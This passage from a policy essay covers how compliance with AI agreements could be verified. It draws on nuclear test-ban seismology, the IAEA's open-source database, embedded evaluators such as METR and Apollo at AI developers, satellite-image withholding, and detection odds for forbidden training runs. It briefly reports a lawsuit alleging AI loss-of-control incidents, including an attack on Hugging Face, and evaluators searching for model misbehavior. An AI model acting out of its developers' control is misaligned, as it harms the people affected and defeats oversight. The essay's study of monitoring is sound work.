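Civilian groups can also use their independence to test methods that governments aren't ready to try. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near each country's nuclear test site. The Soviet Union had stopped testing the previous August and wanted the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration opposed a ban, partly because it doubted that anyone could verify one.

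By July, American university seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, and they soon had three stations within about 200 kilometers of the Soviet site. They found that the hard rock there carried high-frequency waves well, so nearby instruments could detect quite small explosions. Their presence also showed that the Soviet Union would accept foreign instruments in a region it had long kept closed.

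The scientists depended on their governments for visas and for permission to export equipment. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it made the Americans switch off their instruments during the tests. The stations could therefore measure the rock and the background noise, but not the explosions that a treaty would ban. In 1988 the two governments ran their own experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The NRDC project may have made the experiment easier to accept, though the governments also had their own reasons for it.

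Official scientists did similar work for much longer. The Group of Scientific Experts, Daley writes, spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the test-ban treaty. He thinks AI needs the same kind of joint testing in much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises.

An AI version might pair an American and a Chinese university, each with a small cluster. The host would run a secret schedule of training, inference and idle periods. The visitors would try to work out the schedule from thermal images and a power meter outside the building, and both sides would compare the guesses with the real schedule. Nobody has published such a blind test, although claims about telling training from inference depend on one.

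Such a test could also measure false alarms. If a method raises none in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its true false alarm rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing that the rate is below 1% would therefore take about 300 trials without a false alarm, or ten months at one trial a day.

Companies would be more reluctant than universities to host monitoring equipment. A seismometer records little besides earthquakes and explosions, but a power meter at a commercial data center might reveal when a developer is training its next product. The developer would want the meter off during its most important training runs, just as the Soviet military wanted the seismometers off during its tests.

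### How the IAEA uses outside information

The IAEA can follow up on what civilian nuclear monitors publish. According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), the agency evaluates each state roughly once a year, using the state's own reports, inspection results, and other information, including open sources.

A database called the Open Source Information System collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility and predicts how relevant it is. Analysts then confirm or discard each item, each spending five minutes to an hour a day on their own group of countries. If a confirmed item doesn't fit the state's declaration, the agency can ask for an explanation or request access to the site.

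Krawec proposes a public AI equivalent of the IAEA's database, and rates it highly feasible because it needs nobody's permission. A research group could build one, but the IAEA's database is useful mainly because its analysts can compare it with confidential declarations and inspection results. Without those, researchers could use a public AI database to find leads, but they couldn't confirm or rule out many of them.

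The IAEA can't punish violators itself. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes how the agency's findings on Iran led to UN sanctions, negotiations and the 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States left in 2018. The paper credits Iranian whistleblowers with starting this process, but that is probably too generous, since the agency seems to have known about the enrichment site at Natanz first. The paper's other example is Syria's chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stricter measures in the Security Council.

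Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, researchers at Uppsala University, report in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states tend not to demand special inspections when a great power backs the suspected state. They want an AI treaty to start inspections automatically when monitoring data look anomalous, so that no government has to make the accusation. A civilian report could help trigger an inspection, but it shouldn't be enough by itself, because anyone could then force one with a false tip.

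### Who could act on an AI finding today

The European Commission's AI Office has the clearest powers. Under the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists advises the office and can send it a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a systemic risk or has crossed the threshold for extra duties. The Commission can then investigate. A civilian who estimated that an undeclared model had used more than 10^25 FLOP could take the evidence to the panel. An alert would be of little use against a secret project outside Europe whose model never reached the European market.

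National AI institutes have expertise but mostly lack legal powers. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, relies on companies' permission to test unreleased models. Its American counterpart has stopped publishing its research.

Legislators can summon executives to testify in public. Jensen Huang, for example, had to answer senators' questions about Megaspeed. American regulators can also demand internal records, and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into AI developers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

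Courts can obtain evidence that no outsider could collect. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, but the state can now ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over documents.

All of these bodies enforce domestic or European law, and none is responsible for judging whether the United States or China has kept a promise to the other.

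### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that evaluators there would also have "employee-like access".

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had begun work. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without approval. Anthropic may remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model design, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR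 researchers employee-level access*.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access is narrower.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of an employee | No approval needed; limited redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow reviews | Needs Anthropic's permission |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models and records; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
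| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's own safety tests | Findings for OpenAI and the public |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Studies models' internal workings during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has also agreed to have METR look for misbehavior in its largest reinforcement learning run to date. He welcomes the program but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors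 can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain its own limits essential. It is a good rule for any monitor, because readers can then tell whether the monitor found no problems or was prevented from answering the question.

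Most of these assessments concern how models behave, and none checks a limit on training compute. Anthropic lists compute and training details among the commercially sensitive information it can't share publicly, and anyone monitoring a compute threshold would need those details. METR's team may be able to see them, but it is unclear whether it could publish the size of a training run.

UA.News reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. But these developers chose their evaluators and could end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its inspectors. Money is also a problem, because Anthropic directly pays one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators has argued that nobody should assess a developer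 with which they have other significant business.

### When companies withhold images

American companies sell many of the sharp images that monitors use, and the US government can restrict those sales. A 1996 law kept the companies from selling images of Israel sharper than about two meters until 2020, when officials lowered the limit to 40 centimeters. Restrictions in 2026 covered a much larger area.

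After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February, Planet Labs delayed its images of the region by 96 hours and then by two weeks. In April it began withholding them indefinitely, including those taken since 9 March. According to Kurdistan24's *Planet Labs Halts High-Resolution Middle East Imagery Amid Ongoing Conflict*, the restricted area covered all of Iran, the Gulf states and other conflict areas, and Vantor imposed similar limits. Planet said it was acting voluntarily at the US government's request, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*. The government also licenses the companies and is their main customer, and the researcher Ollie Ballinger says in Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026) that this makes them very sensitive to its pressure.

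Planet restored its Middle East images in early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reports that companies were withholding images again by the end of November. US officials fear that Iran uses the images to target American bases, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). The fear is reasonable, though Ballinger points out that Iran can get images from Chinese satellites. The companies' images had also shown damage to a school and to American bases that the administration had played down.

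Europe's free images were not a complete substitute. In July the EU published a decision to delay images of the Gulf of Oman at the US government's request, then declared it void two weeks later. In October, Williams (2026), in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, found that Sentinel images of Gaza and parts of the West Bank were appearing 24 hours late. The European Commission then confirmed that it was restricting some images but would not say where, according to Digi24's *CE limitează accesul la imaginile din satelit ale unor zone*.

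Data centers take many months to build, so a delay of a day or even two weeks in releasing images would hardly affect a monitor, but indefinite withholding would. Planet's restricted zone included the United Arab Emirates, where satellite images had shown that Khazna's claim about its steel structures in Ajman was premature. Images of the zone stayed off the market for almost four months, about as long as Khazna's claim took to become true. Free Sentinel images would still have shown bare ground there, but their ten-meter resolution is too coarse for counting cooling fans.

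Monitors can reduce the risk by buying from companies in several countries and keeping their own archives. An agreement could also help. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses in past treaties, all bilateral, that forbid interference with the other side's national technical means. An AI agreement could extend this protection to commercial images of declared data centers, with a wartime exception that expires unless the parties renew it.

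### Better monitoring is also better spying

The image restrictions fit an explanation of why arms control is rare that Daley takes from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. A state needs enough access to know whether its rival is complying, but the same access may reveal the rival's weaknesses. If no level of access would both reassure one side and be safe for the other, they won't reach an agreement, even when both would prefer one that worked.

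Daley thinks AI makes this worse because the inspected state must also worry that a rival could later use better software to learn more from stored data. He wants monitoring systems to be "filterable", so that the inspected state can check what a system collected, kept and passed on. A filterable meter might report only whether a training run stayed below the threshold. Researchers have shown in six narrow tasks that they can limit what leaks out, but Daley accepts that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

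Civilian evidence can't be filtered in this way. Epoch publishes the location and power of 96 sites to everyone, including potential attackers. Most of this information was already public, but a compiled list is more useful than scattered permits. Civilian monitors could reasonably leave out details that matter more to an attacker than to a verifier, such as which substation a site can't run without.

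### How much verification is enough

Daley also draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which she argues that technical evidence narrows the debate about what counts as "adequate" but politicians decide it. The dispute over hidden nuclear tests is a good example. A state can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which weakens the seismic signal by a factor of up to about 70:

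1,000 tons ÷ 70 ≈ 14 tons

A 1-kiloton test in an underground cavity could therefore look like a fairly ordinary mining blast. Opponents of a test ban argued that this made the ban unverifiable. Supporters replied that it would be very hard to dig such a cavity in secret and keep the radioactive gas inside. Both sides had sound technical points, but how much risk to accept couldn't be decided by physics.

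The same disagreement could arise over AI with no dispute about the numbers. Suppose monitors have a 40% chance of catching any one forbidden training run, and a violator needs three runs to get a useful model. If the chances are independent:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − 0.6^3 ≈ 78%

Supporters would say few governments would risk those odds, while opponents would say monitors would probably miss the one run that mattered most. Daley expects some opponents to present each possible way of cheating as proof that the agreement is useless, and to demand more intrusive inspections. This is plausible given the history of the test ban.

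Monitors can help by publishing what size of violation they could detect, how quickly and how often, instead of calling an agreement "verifiable" or "unverifiable". They should also consider when to publish. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of cheating. Mayhew and colleagues think the lesson is that governments should raise such concerns early and privately, because positions become fixed once a dispute is public. A civilian who finds a possible violation could give the evidence to the agreement's own commission first, with a fixed date for publication so that nobody can suppress it.

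### Independence and access

Confidential sources and US officials helped nuclear monitors study Natanz and Yongbyon, but relying on them made some findings harder for readers to check.

AI monitors face the same choice with companies as well as governments, and they have less money to avoid it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Toma thought nuclear groups would lack $5 million a year, which would hire at most ten such engineers.

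No single group needs both access and complete independence. Some can work inside companies under confidentiality rules, while others use only public evidence and take no money from the companies or governments they monitor. The two kinds of group could check each other's work. Outsiders have rarely been able to test their estimates of training compute against the true figures. METR's staff at Anthropic might be able to compare ten published estimates with the company's records and report only how many were within a factor of two. Readers would learn how far to trust the method, and Anthropic wouldn't have to reveal the size of any particular training run.
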